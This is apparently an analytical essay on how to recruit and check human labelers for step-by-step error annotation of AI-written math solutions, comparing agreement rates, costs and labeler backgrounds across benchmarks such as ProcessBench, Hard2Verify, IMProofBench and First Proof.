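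In one problem, Carl sells watermelons for $3 each and comes home with $105 and 18 watermelons, and the question is how many he started with. The model multiplies 18 by $3, as if Carl had sold those 18, and gets $54. It then subtracts $54 from $105 to get $51, divides by $3 and gives 17 as the answer. The arithmetic is right, but Carl still has the 18 watermelons. He sold 35 others, so he started with 53. Finding the error takes careful reading and no mathematics beyond primary school, and the teachers classified it as misunderstanding the question.

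A second teacher labeled 10% of the solutions, and kappa was 0.75. This is much higher than the 0.35 for Uesato and colleagues' labelers, but it doesn't show that teachers are better labelers. Both projects used GSM8K and supplied reference solutions, but the teachers' set included many solutions with wrong answers, which labelers can easily spot by checking the reference solution. Uesato and colleagues measured agreement only on solutions with right answers, where labelers can't tell from the final answer that a step was bad.

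The comparison with *ROSCOE* has the same weakness, since the tasks were so different. It still suggests that a project can recruit good labelers online for less than $30 an hour. Daheim and colleagues filtered people by profession and track record, gave them a practice problem and supplied a reference solution, and any of these steps could explain why the labelers did well.

The teachers' agreement also depended heavily on what they were asked to judge. Daheim and colleagues later asked four of them whether AI-written descriptions of the errors were right, and kappa fell to 0.30. Kappa was between 0.13 and 0.25 when they rated whether an AI tutor's replies addressed the student's mistake, were factually correct and gave useful guidance. These figures are imprecise because they come from only nine conversations. But the raters came from the same pool and worked on the same kind of problem,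 so the drop is hard to attribute to a lack of mathematical knowledge.

Work at this level can be fast. Annotators for *MATHWELL* (2024), which generates word problems for schools, spent an average of 48 seconds on each problem. In a sample that more than one person reviewed, they agreed on whether a problem was accurate 95.5% of the time. But they judged whole problems, which is easier than finding a bad step, and these figures don't measure how a strict time limit would affect accuracy. A project that wants to pay per solution or set a quota should first time its own labelers on check problems.

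### Stronger models make harder mistakes

The solutions in these studies came from models much weaker than today's. The PRM800K solutions came from an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it with human feedback. The teachers read GPT-3.5's mistakes. Uesato and colleagues used a model that got 22% of grade-school problems wrong, even after they had fine-tuned it and taken the most common of its 96 answers to each problem. Generalists did well partly because such models make mistakes that an attentive adult can see.

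Even in the results of Uesato and colleagues, agreement on errors fell as the models improved. For the model with the worst reasoning, both labelers flagged 7.9% of the solutions with right answers. For the best model, at least one labeler flagged 6.8% of these solutions, but the two never flagged the same one. Their 93% agreement came entirely from solutions that neither flagged. When real errors are this rare, most flags may be false alarms or disputes about wording, and a project that relies on a single labeler can't tell which flags are real errors.

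Choosing solutions that are likely to contain errors keeps real errors common and gives labelers more difficult ones than a random sample would. Lightman and colleagues did this by looking for solutions that reached a wrong answer but got a high score from their reward model. This method requires knowing the right answer, and it mostly leaves out solutions that reach it through bad reasoning.

AI can now compete with generalists at labeling steps in easy problems. For *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), three master's students labeled 116 solutions to grade-school math problems to check GPT-4's step labels, and the researchers found the two sets of labels highly consistent. If a 2023 model could do this, paying people to label every step of such solutions is hard to justify today, except to check the AI labels.

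### When to use generalists

The evidence supports using generalists for school mathematics, up to high-school competition problems with a final answer. It is less certain at the top of this range, because PRM800K has no published error rate and its labelers' backgrounds are unknown. Zheng and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level expertise for *ProcessBench*, which extends to olympiad problems. A project near the boundary can test candidates by asking them to solve the problems. People who can solve most of them will probably be able to label errors in the solutions, while those who can't will have to judge each line by whether it looks plausible.

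Each problem should also have a known final answer, and preferably a reference solution. A labeler who has the answer knows that a solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, and in algebra the answer can help them find the step. It is less useful when the model's answer is right, and may make labelers less careful. The hidden checks should therefore include some solutions that reach the right answer through a false step, as the face-mask solution does, and the project should score these separately. A generalist labeling a proof usually has no final answer to use.

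Splitting a solution into short steps helps a generalist only if the reason for each step is written down or the generalist can supply it. In the fraction problem, anyone who can expand brackets can check the move from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14. An equally short step in a proof might be that a minimum exists, and the labeler would have to know which theorem guarantees this and check its conditions.

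Screening has to continue after labeling starts, and it should include correct steps as well as errors. A labeler who flags anything slightly odd can find most of the planted errors but also mark many correct steps as wrong. With a few hundred check steps per person, a project can estimate sensitivity and specificity separately and decide whether someone needs more training or should leave.

It also helps to have two generalists label a sample of the real solutions and to read their disagreements. If they mostly disagree over wording, as people could over "2 days in a day", a clearer rule and a second reader should resolve most of the disagreements. If they can't tell whether a theorem applies, the project needs people who know more mathematics.

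## When the work needs graduate mathematicians

Knowing the correct final answer helps a labeler less as problems become harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and picked solutions so that half ended in the right answer. Labelers found a faulty step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Checking only the final answer would therefore miss about 3% of the faulty GSM8K solutions and 34% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones. A different mix of right and wrong answers would change these two percentages, but the Omni-MATH figure would probably still be higher.

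Pandit and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the problems in *ProcessBench* are open-ended, compared with 78.5% in their own *Hard2Verify*. Open-ended problems often have no final answer to check.

This is a good reason to expect generalists to struggle with such material, but neither project tested any generalists. Both hired people with advanced training from the start. The projects' records of how hard those people found the work are indirect evidence of how generalists would do.

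### Three to five readers per solution

After their tutorial and examination, the doctoral-level *ProcessBench* labelers had to find the first error in each solution or report that there was none. Zheng and colleagues gave them four kinds of error to look for: wrong calculations or formulas, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. Labelers could also use their own judgment to identify errors outside this list.

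The models that wrote the solutions divided them into steps unevenly. Some put a line break in the middle of a thought, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues therefore had another language model redivide the text before anyone labeled it. Otherwise, two people who spotted the same mistake could have had trouble saying which step it was in.

Three labelers read each solution. If their answers differed, a fourth person read it, and then a fifth if necessary, until three people agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of the five readers gave the same answer.

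Zheng and colleagues also gave the labelers reference solutions, because people hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. The instructions still required them to check every step of the model's work.

The next table shows how many people had to read a solution before three of them agreed. It covers only the solutions that the project kept.

| Collection | Faulty solutions: three readers | Faulty: four | Faulty: five | Error-free solutions: three readers |
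|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Labelers agreed much more often on the error-free solutions, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they were better at recognising correct work. There is only one way to report that a solution has no error, whereas labelers can mark the first error in a nine-step solution at any of nine steps. Two labelers can therefore both see that a solution is wrong and still disagree about which step contains the first error.

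This is almost certainly what happened with GSM8K. Of its 207 faulty solutions, 200 ended in a wrong answer, which a labeler with the reference solution could easily see. Nearly all the disagreement must have been about which step to blame. Labelers with doctoral-level training initially disagreed on a third of these solutions, but the problems were grade-school level, so it is very unlikely that they lacked the mathematics.

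The decline in agreement from GSM8K to Omni-MATH is better evidence that labelers had trouble with the mathematics itself. Some of the decline may come from length, though, because faulty solutions averaged 5.3 steps in GSM8K and 8.6 in Omni-MATH, which gave labelers more places to disagree.

The table also overstates how often the labelers agreed, because it leaves out the discarded solutions. The first three readers agreed on about 66% of the kept solutions. If the project kept 70% of everything it labeled, they agreed on only about 46% of the total.

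This disagreement added a lot of work. The published percentages imply about 11,900 readings of the 3,400 solutions that the project kept. If every discarded solution went to five people, those took another 7,300 or so. That makes between five and six expert readings for each solution in the final dataset, and nearly two fifths of all the readings were of discarded solutions.

### How often one labeler dissents

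The same figures give a rough estimate of q, the probability that a labeler disagrees with the project's final label. The estimate assumes that labelers dissent independently and that dissenters never outvote the others.

- Three readers are enough if none of them dissents, which has probability (1 − q)³.
- Four are needed if exactly one of the first three dissents, which can happen in three ways, and the fourth agrees with the other two. The probability is 3q(1 − q)³.
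- Five are needed if exactly two of the first four dissent, which can happen in six ways, and the fifth agrees with the other two. The probability is 6q²(1 − q)³.

Dividing by the first expression removes the common factor, so the ratio of four-reader to three-reader solutions should be 3q, and the ratio of five-reader to three-reader solutions should be 6q². For faulty Omni-MATH solutions, the first ratio is 25.6 / 47.8, or about 0.54, which gives a q of about 18%. But the second ratio is 26.6 / 47.8, or about 0.56, which gives a q of about 30%.

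| Faulty solutions from | q, from four-reader solutions | q, from five-reader solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 17% |
| MATH | 14% | 21% |
| OlympiadBench | 15% | 27% |
| Omni-MATH | 18% | 30% |

If q were the same for every solution in a collection, the two columns would match, but too many solutions needed a fifth reader. The discard rate is also too high. With a q of 30%, the highest estimate in the table, five readers would fail to produce three matching labels only about 16% of the time. A discard rate of 30% would require a q of about 39%, and the real rate includes easy problems and error-free solutions, where dissent was much rarer.

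The most likely explanation is that dissent clusters on hard or ambiguous solutions. Suppose labelers dissent 5% of the time on half the solutions and 50% of the time on the other half. Then three labelers would be enough for 66% of the kept solutions, four for 21% and five for 13%, which is very close to the GSM8K figures. The project would also discard a quarter of the solutions it labeled. Many other splits and dissent rates would fit about as well, so the even split is not an estimate of how many solutions were hard.

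Differences between labelers can't easily explain the mismatch. If a few labelers were careless but the project assigned people to solutions at random, their dissents would be scattered across the dataset and the two estimates would still agree. The fourth and fifth readers may have known they were settling a dispute and behaved differently, which might account for some of the gap.

Clustering limits what a project can gain by adding labelers. On the easy half of the example, three people almost always agree and a fourth is rarely needed. On the hard half, five people still fail to settle half the solutions, and hiring more labelers of the same kind for the unsettled ones would mostly produce more disagreement.

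### What the discards hide

In the example, labelers discard half the hard solutions and almost none of the easy ones, so hard solutions fall from half of what they read to a third of what the project keeps. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding solutions may have biased *ProcessBench* toward easier ones, and that some of the discarded solutions may have been too hard for their labelers. A person or AI that scores well on the remaining solutions could do considerably worse on the full set.

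The 30% also combines two problems with different remedies. Labelers may have been unable to follow the mathematics, which would call for stronger mathematicians. Or they may have understood it but disagreed about what counts as the first error, which would call for a clearer rule. The GSM8K figures suggest that such disagreement was common even where all the labelers could follow the mathematics.

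Asking labelers to write a reason for each flag would help separate the two. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LSR-Ben* for solutions to science and logic problems. Each solution went to three labelers with bachelor's degrees, who looked for the first error. When they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their answers or argue back, for up to two rounds. The project kept a solution if at least two of the three ended up agreeing.

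Sun and colleagues discarded only about 15% of their solutions, and all three labelers agreed on between 72% and 92% of the rest, depending on the subject. These figures don't show that bachelor's-level labelers agree more often than doctoral-level ones, because the subjects were different, two matching labels were enough instead of three, and the researchers counted agreement after the labelers had seen each other's arguments. Labelers could skip a solution if they felt they didn't know enough to judge it. A mathematics project could usefully copy that rule, since a guess looks just like an informed label once it is in the dataset.

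In fewer than 1% of cases in *ProcessBench*, the labelers agreed that a solution had no error although its final answer was wrong. Most of these were olympiad-level problems. Unless the reference answer was wrong, three experts had missed a mistake even with the correct answer available to them. Zheng and colleagues could find and remove these cases only because the answers didn't match. This check can't catch a bad step that three labelers miss in a solution with the right answer, so the labels probably contain some errors of this kind. Zheng and colleagues also warn that some of their error locations may be wrong, particularly for the olympiad problems.

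### Sixteen minutes a step

*Hard2Verify* gave its labelers a harder task, which was to label every step of solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, among the strongest models of 2025. Pandit and colleagues hired the labelers through Turing, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They describe them as "PhD-level math experts", but only 35 of the 52 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The other 17 may have been excellent, perhaps with strong contest records, but the description slightly overstates the group's credentials.

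Pandit and colleagues first labelled three solutions themselves. They then went through samples with the labelers and revised the instructions based on their feedback. During the main work, they sent out solutions in batches and spot-checked the results. Each solution went through one round of labelling and three rounds of review.

Labelling took an average of 90 minutes per solution and reviewing took 63. For 200 solutions, that comes to 510 hours, which matches the "over 500 hours" that Pandit and colleagues report. The 63 minutes seem to cover all three reviews, because the total would be 930 hours if each review took that long. The 1,860 steps took about 16 minutes each on average, with nearly ten for the first label and nearly seven for the reviews.

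One rejected step illustrates what labelers spend their time on. In a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases and relied on Weyl's equidistribution theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem is that the fractional parts of the multiples of an irrational number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The labelers objected that the step left out a case and lacked the estimate and the choice of n that the argument needed.

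A careful generalist might have found the missing case by listing the possibilities, since the step covered only odd values of a whole number. But deciding whether a proof includes enough to justify using Weyl's theorem takes someone who knows the theorem or can learn it well enough in the time available.

Besides the official solutions, labelers could use the internet, Python, the algebra program Mathematica and language models, although only as aids. Language models are the most worrying of these because *Hard2Verify* exists to test AI checkers, and a labeler who asks a model about a difficult step may adopt the same kind of mistake that the benchmark is supposed to expose. Asking labelers to record their own verdict before they consult a model would reduce this risk.

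Pandit and colleagues describe the three reviews as agreement checks, but their description doesn't include an agreement rate or the share of labels that reviewers changed. That makes it hard to tell how much the reviews improved the labels. If reviewers corrected 15% of the labels in the first review and 1% in the third, the process was working and the last review was barely worth paying for. If they changed 1% every time, the first labelers may have been very good, or the reviewers may have tended to accept the existing labels.

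The two projects also dealt with hard cases in opposite ways. Pandit and colleagues had three models attempt 80 problems, producing 240 solutions. They dropped about 40 before labeling, for reasons such as having only a few long, dense steps, and labeled all the rest. *Hard2Verify* therefore includes difficult solutions that the *ProcessBench* rules might have excluded, but a reader can't tell which of its labels the experts argued about.

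With 52 people, the project also had little chance to find out how well each one labeled steps. If they shared the work equally, each person worked less than ten hours and gave the first label to about 36 steps, of which about 15 were incorrect. Even with perfect gold labels, a sensitivity of 70% measured on 15 incorrect steps would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. Ten people working the same total hours would each provide much more data and have longer to get used to the rules, but they would be less likely to cover every topic.

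At 16 minutes a step, graduate mathematicians can label a test set but not a large training set. Labelling 800,000 steps, about as many as PRM800K contains, would take more than 210,000 hours, or over a hundred years of full-time work for one person. Most steps in PRM800K are short lines of school algebra that take far less time to label, so this estimate applies only to labelling olympiad proofs on the same scale.

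### Labelers with less specialised training

Some projects have used people with less mathematical training on problems between grade-school and university level. *MathDebugger* used 30 graduate students in science and engineering as labelers and 10 reviewers to check their work. Candidates had to read English well, have a high enough score on a university entrance examination in mathematics, and have completed the core undergraduate mathematics courses. Only the students whose fields are close to mathematics would count as graduate mathematicians.

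They worked on new problems that language models had written by imitating GSM8K and MATH. Each labeler had to solve the problem before judging the model's answer. This is slower than giving labelers reference solutions, but it means nobody judges an answer to a problem they can't solve. The work took two months and cost about $50,000, or roughly $8 for each of the 6,000 questions and answers in the final dataset.

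Labelers agreed less about whether an answer was correct on the harder, MATH-style problems (Fleiss's kappa of 0.76) than on the easier, GSM8K-style ones (0.87). The mix of right and wrong answers doesn't explain the difference. About 20% of the answers to the easier problems were wrong, compared with 37% for the harder ones, and that change would normally raise kappa if the labelers' skill stayed constant.

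*MathDebugger* also gives kappa for each type of error in the answers:

| Type of error | GSM8K-style problems | MATH-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Computation | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Expression | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Agreement fell the most on computational errors, which is surprising because they are supposed to be easy to spot. The labelling rule may be responsible. An error counts as logic if the first equation is wrong, and as computation if the equation is right but the working goes wrong. "18 × 3 = 44" is clearly a computational error, but in a long piece of algebra, one person may see a slip in the working where another sees a misapplied method. The figure of 0.87 for expression errors, which cover incomplete or badly worded answers, is based on only 15 cases and deserves little weight.

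These kappas are all probably somewhat higher than a new project should expect. *MathDebugger* left out answers with more than one type of error, and answers with several independent errors that labelers couldn't put in order. It also excluded the work of anyone whose accuracy fell below 90%. Because 30.5% of the answers were wrong, someone who never marked a correct answer wrong could still meet that floor while missing almost a third of the errors.

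*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) set an even lower requirement, a bachelor's degree, but it also trained its labelers and selected them by their results on a small set of test problems in each subject. The dataset covers seven subjects and includes 918 solutions by GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Mistral Medium to multiple-choice mathematics questions. Labelers had to find the first error, explain it and correct it.

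Two people labeled each solution, and a quality controller settled any disagreement about whether it was correct or where the error was. Labelers who had not worked on the problem then reviewed the result, and four senior controllers checked a random 10% at the end. Another 14 quality controllers monitored the work each week, so Zeng and colleagues presumably spent much of the money they saved on qualifications on supervision.

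The task was also easier than the one in *ProcessBench*. Only 16% of the mathematics solutions were correct, and the project automatically classed any solution with a wrong final answer as incorrect, so labelers usually knew that there was an error and only had to find it. They also used a narrower definition of an error, which covered only the first step whose wrong condition, assumption or calculation put the correct answer out of reach. A slip that the model later recovered from would not count. *MR-Ben* is a useful example of how to organise bachelor's-level labelers, but it can't show that they would cope with olympiad proofs.

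### Testing whether generalists are enough

A project whose material falls between these cases can run a pilot before committing to the higher cost. It could give each solution to three to five generalists under the *ProcessBench* stopping rule, then estimate q separately for the solutions that had four readers and those that had five. If the five-reader estimate is much higher, the disputes are concentrated in particular solutions, and the project can start with the labelers' written reasons for those.

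Low estimates of q are less reassuring than they look, because generalists who don't know a theorem will agree that a step using it is fine. The pilot should therefore include a graduate mathematician who reads a sample of the solutions that every generalist passed. Reading twenty olympiad proofs, at two or three hours each, would take about a week and a half. The sample should include as many solutions as possible that end in the right answer or have no final answer.

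## When it needs competition experts or specialists in the field

A graduate degree in mathematics prepares a labeler better for some hard proofs than for others. An olympiad proof may need little beyond school mathematics and still be hard to follow, because it combines tricks that few university courses teach. A competition expert has practiced such arguments for years. A research proof can be straightforward except for one step that cites a theorem from a specialist paper. To check that step, the labeler has to know whether the theorem exists and under what conditions it holds, which a field specialist will often know already.

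Without a direct comparison of competition experts and field specialists, nobody can say how much better each group is on the kind of problem it specializes in. Most of the available figures also come from grades for whole proofs, which are only a rough guide to how well the same people would label individual steps.

### What an olympiad grader checks

The second problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. Contestants have to prove that P has a root that isn't a real number. The reference solution in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction:

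- It is enough to treat the case n = k + 1, with P written as (x + r₁)(x + r₂)…(x + rₙ).
- Removing one factor at a time gives n polynomials, each with a zero coefficient. Their first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves n − 2 positions for the zeros. So two of the polynomials, say those without x + r₁ and x + r₂, have a zero in the same position, xᵐ.
- Let Q be the product of the other factors, and let b and c be its coefficients of xᵐ and xᵐ⁻¹. Then r₂b + c = 0 and r₁b + c = 0, so b and c are both zero.
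- A polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients can't have only distinct real roots, but Q does.

The third step subtracts one equation from the other to get (r₁ − r₂)b = 0, which implies b = 0 only because r₁ and r₂ are different. The problem rules out repeated roots, but a proof may go straight to b = 0 without mentioning this. The marking scheme takes off one point out of seven for that gap. In a step-labelling project, labelers could reasonably disagree about whether the step is correct, because its conclusion is true but its justification is missing.

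Five graders marked 435 model-written proofs of problems from six contests in this way for the paper's dataset, ProofBench. The graders had experience of national olympiads or of the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. They could give full credit to a proof that took another valid route.

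Of the proofs, 41% had more than one grader, and those graders' scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Two people choosing scores from 0 to 7 at random would come that close only 34% of the time. Chance agreement here would be higher because low scores were common. The average on the hardest contest was only 1.26, and graders who mostly give 0 or 1 will often agree by chance. The graders' agreement is still good for such a demanding scale.

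The graders might agree less on step labels than on scores. Scores of 6 and 7 count as agreement here, but the graders may differ by that point because only one of them deducted it for the missing remark that r₁ and r₂ differ. Two graders can also give the same score for different reasons. In the olympiad problem, a proof with a flawed argument for the last step can get at most 5, and a proof that loses only the two points for the third step also gets 5. If one grader found the error in the third step and the other found it in the last, they could both give 5.

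Graders' confidence also cannot replace a second reading, because graders can disagree on many more proofs than they would flag as uncertain. The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* rarely flagged a verdict as uncertain, while about one in eight of the double-marked proofs in ProofBench received scores at least two points apart. The comparison is rough, since the two projects used different proofs and a verdict is simpler than a score out of seven.

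Human graders are still worth paying for on these problems because, according to *QEDBENCH*, AI graders often overrate proofs. *QEDBENCH* cites *The Open Proof Corpus* and *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) as evidence. *Proof or Bluff?* tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

### Proofs from university courses

Field knowledge matters more when problems draw on a particular branch of university mathematics. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had three people grade answers to 11 graduate-level problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points and connecting lines. All three had long taught and graded graduate mathematics, and they worked from a graph theory expert's reference solutions. The graders may do their own research in other fields, so they are best treated as graduate mathematicians with a specialist's answer key.

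Five models attempted each problem twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The graders gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and then each converted their own scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect. Kappa for these verdicts was:

| Pair of graders | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
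| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Nader and colleagues take the fall from 0.77 to 0.48 as a sign that experts have different thresholds for partial credit. They may be right, but there were only 55 answers per prompt type, and about a quarter were correct. Each kappa therefore has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so chance could explain much of the variation in the table. The averages of 0.68 and 0.61 are more informative. Experienced graders with a reference solution still disagreed about a fair number of proofs.

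Some of the difficulty came from the length of the answers and had little to do with graph theory. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote nearly 4,000 words per answer with the plain prompt and about 7,600 with the other, while GPT-5 wrote about 240 with the plain prompt. The graders reported that they struggled to find Gemini's main argument. Reading 7,600 words will tire a specialist too, and a labelling project would first have to divide them into steps.

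*QEDBENCH* went further by matching evaluators to problems in the areas where they publish, but it did not require a doctorate. Some evaluators had one, while others were doctoral students or had only taken doctoral-level courses. The 48 evaluators covered ten subjects, or about five per subject if each person covered one.

The evaluators chose from six scores, with 0.9 for a sound proof with small flaws in the writing. They also explained each score and marked where the errors were, and these marks are the closest to step labels in any of the university-level projects. Evaluation took more than 1,000 hours for about 1,300 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof, usually split between two people. The first labelers in *Hard2Verify* took 90 minutes per solution, but they had to judge every step of an olympiad solution. An evaluator who gives one score can skim the routine parts.

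*QEDBENCH* also shows how a specialist's knowledge can change the marking rules as well as the judgments. Its expert marking scheme allows a proof to leave out a step that a specialist would find trivial, but its course-specific scheme follows the standard of an undergraduate class, where the same omission could be marked as an error.

### Why a problem's author may be the best grader

For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked research mathematicians to write problems in their own areas and then grade the models' answers. Graders give each answer 0 to 3 points, where 2 means major progress and 3 means a complete solution. They also answer eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contains incorrect logic or cites results that don't exist.

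To test the grading, the project had several people independently grade answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons between graders. The scores matched exactly in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point in 89.6%. The paper's main text gives only the second figure, rounded to 90%, and calls the agreement high. But on a four-point scale, two people scoring at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time. The 87.5% in ProofBench is stronger evidence of agreement because its scale has eight points, although its graders also had marking schemes and easier background mathematics.

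The 89.6% agreement figure also includes cases where one grader gives 3 and another gives 2. On the *IMProofBench* scale, that one-point difference means they disagree about whether the problem has been solved.

The yes-or-no questions show where agreement breaks down:

| What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final result was correct | 93.7% |
| Whether the answer cited invented results | 74.4% |
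| Whether it contained a calculation error | 70.4% |
| Whether it contained incorrect logic | 66.7% |

The question about incorrect logic is the closest to a step label, and it had the lowest agreement of the eight. If two graders answer "yes" equally often, they will agree by chance at least half the time on a yes-or-no question, so 66.7% agreement would mean a kappa of at most about 0.33, ignoring the form's "not sure" option. These graders only had to say whether an answer contained a logical error somewhere, and agreement on which step was wrong could hardly be higher and would probably be lower.

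Schmitt and colleagues read through the disagreements and found that the second grader sometimes marked a valid solution as incorrect because the grader didn't know that a result cited by the model was real and applied to the problem. They expect this to happen much less with a problem's author, who knows the surrounding literature better.

This is a convincing reason to prefer the problem's author for judging citations, though the paper doesn't say how many of the disagreements had this cause. It also concerns only false alarms, so it isn't evidence that authors miss fewer errors. Authors also have weaknesses. Someone who has spent weeks on one approach may be slow to follow a different one, and can't independently check their own reference solution. *IMProofBench* addresses the second weakness by having another expert review each problem and its solution in advance. This is impossible for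 23 of the 77 problems, which the paper describes as open research questions. For these, the problem's author may have no solution to compare with the model's answer.

The argument applies most strongly to the mistakes that Schmitt and colleagues describe as typical. A model often makes a single false claim or simplifying assumption in an otherwise sound answer and confidently presents it as a "well-known result". Several models sometimes take the same false shortcut, so a labeler can't safely accept a claim just because it appears in two answers. Someone who knows the area can recognise the claim as false, while anyone else has to look it up and may not know what to search for.

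Solutions to research-level problems also contain errors that a labeler can spot without knowing the field. One *IMProofBench* question asks for a formula that counts certain graphs used in algebraic geometry. The formula depends on a whole number g, called the genus. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated the counts for g = 2, 3 and 4, then used them as proof that the formula was quadratic. But for any three values, some quadratic or simpler formula fits, so these counts don't prove that. The true formula is cubic, with terms that change in a cycle of six. A competition expert who had never heard of these graphs would probably flag the faulty step at once.

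### Three ways a citation can mislead a reader

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems try to prove results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten questions and warned that a human expert would have to judge the answers, since a question may have several valid proofs. According to Scientific American, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten in the team's own tests, but only two were correct.

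OpenAI's attempt at the second question is the closest thing to a documented case of capable readers accepting a proof that specialists later rejected. The question is about representations of matrix groups, a technical area close to number theory. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company first believed its proof was likely correct, then changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by the wider community. OpenAI still considered its proofs of questions 4 and 6 likely to be correct, and one of its researchers remarked that those questions came from fields familiar to many of the team. This fits the idea that people judge proofs better in their own fields. However, OpenAI did not say which step failed in the proof of question 2 or who first accepted it, so those readers may have been specialists who missed something.

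The second batch is much better documented. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had 30 specialists referee 39 solutions from four AI systems. Two or three referees in the problem's field reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it.

One of the rejected solutions contains steps that need very different readers to check them. In the problem, several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each lands heads independently with probability p. The task is to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, however the weight is divided among the coins.

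The solution correctly showed that this fails for every p above 1/3, apart from 1/2 and 1. A competition expert could check such a claim with a few coins:

- At p = 0.6, take two coins of weight 1/2. Both must land heads to reach 0.6, which happens with probability 0.36.
- At p = 0.4, take three coins of weight 1/3. At least two must land heads, which happens with probability 0.352.

In both cases, the probability is below p. The rest of the argument relied on two lemmas attributed to published papers. The referees could find neither lemma in those papers, and the solution gave no valid derivation of either. They then constructed an explicit counterexample to the first lemma, and all three recommended rejection.

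A strong competition expert might also have found the counterexample, since it concerns an elementary-looking claim about probability. But they would have needed a reason to doubt the lemma, and people tend to trust a lemma cited from a published paper. The specialists had another reason to read a short proof of the inequality for all p up to 1/3 very carefully. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected that proving it all the way to 1/3 could be about as hard as settling a conjecture that has been partly open for almost 40 years.

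In another rejected solution, the cited theorem was real but did not apply. Richard Schwartz had proved that a flat strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to make a smooth Möbius band, which is a strip joined end to end with a half twist. The theorem applies only to paper that doesn't stretch. For First Proof, he set a similar problem about maps that do change lengths, and one AI system applied his earlier theorem to it directly. The solution included a statement that it was incomplete, so it was easy to reject. The step itself is harder to label, because someone who looks up the theorem will find that it exists and gives exactly the number in the question.

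The second graders in *IMProofBench* made the opposite mistake when they rejected real theorems that did apply. Labelers outside the field can therefore go wrong in either direction, and a rule such as "reject any theorem you don't recognise" would only exchange missed errors for false alarms:

| The cited result | Correct step label | Likely mistake by a labeler outside the field |
|---|---|---|
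| Is real, and its conditions hold | Correct | Rejects it as invented |
| Is real, but its conditions fail | Incorrect | Confirms that it exists and accepts the step |
| Is false and missing from the cited paper | Incorrect | Trusts the citation |

In *First Proof Second Batch*, referees found a citation that was wrong, invented or didn't support the claim in 12 of the 39 solutions. A careful graduate mathematician can catch an invented paper by looking up the source, but checking whether a theorem's conditions hold may require most of a specialist's background.

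All the referees worked in the relevant fields, so the second batch can't show how often other mathematicians would have accepted these steps. The work also takes considerable specialist time. Thirty people attended a two-day meeting to produce between two and three reports per solution, or about three or four reports per person. The rules of the third batch take this time into account by allowing a negative score for an incorrect solution, while a blank one scores zero, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains.

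### What a grade leaves out

Referees in the second batch rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. To separate minor from major errors, they asked themselves whether they would trust another mathematician in the field to make the correction without checking it afterwards. Projects that label errors as recoverable or fatal could use the same test, but it only works if the labelers know the field well enough to predict how a repair would go.

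The grades can't be converted into step labels. One solution to the first problem got "minor revisions" from all three referees because it didn't cite similar earlier arguments. Another solution could get the same grade for a small mathematical error. A project that labeled every step of a "minor revisions" proof as correct would be right about the solution with missing citations but would miss the error in the other.

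Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to work through routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes with a reference to "standard arguments". Suppose such a proof has 50 steps, and the only error is a false lemma. A labeler who checks the routine algebra perfectly but accepts the lemma has an accuracy of 98% and a sensitivity of zero. Specialists who grade the whole proof would probably reject it, and they would be right, but labeling every step as incorrect because of that grade would mislabel the 49 correct steps.

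*RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes research-level AI proofs that fail because they leave out something necessary. The *Hard2Verify* labelers encountered the same fault and had no written step to mark. A grader can lower the score for an omission, but a labeler needs a rule for where to record it, for example at the first step that relies on the missing part.

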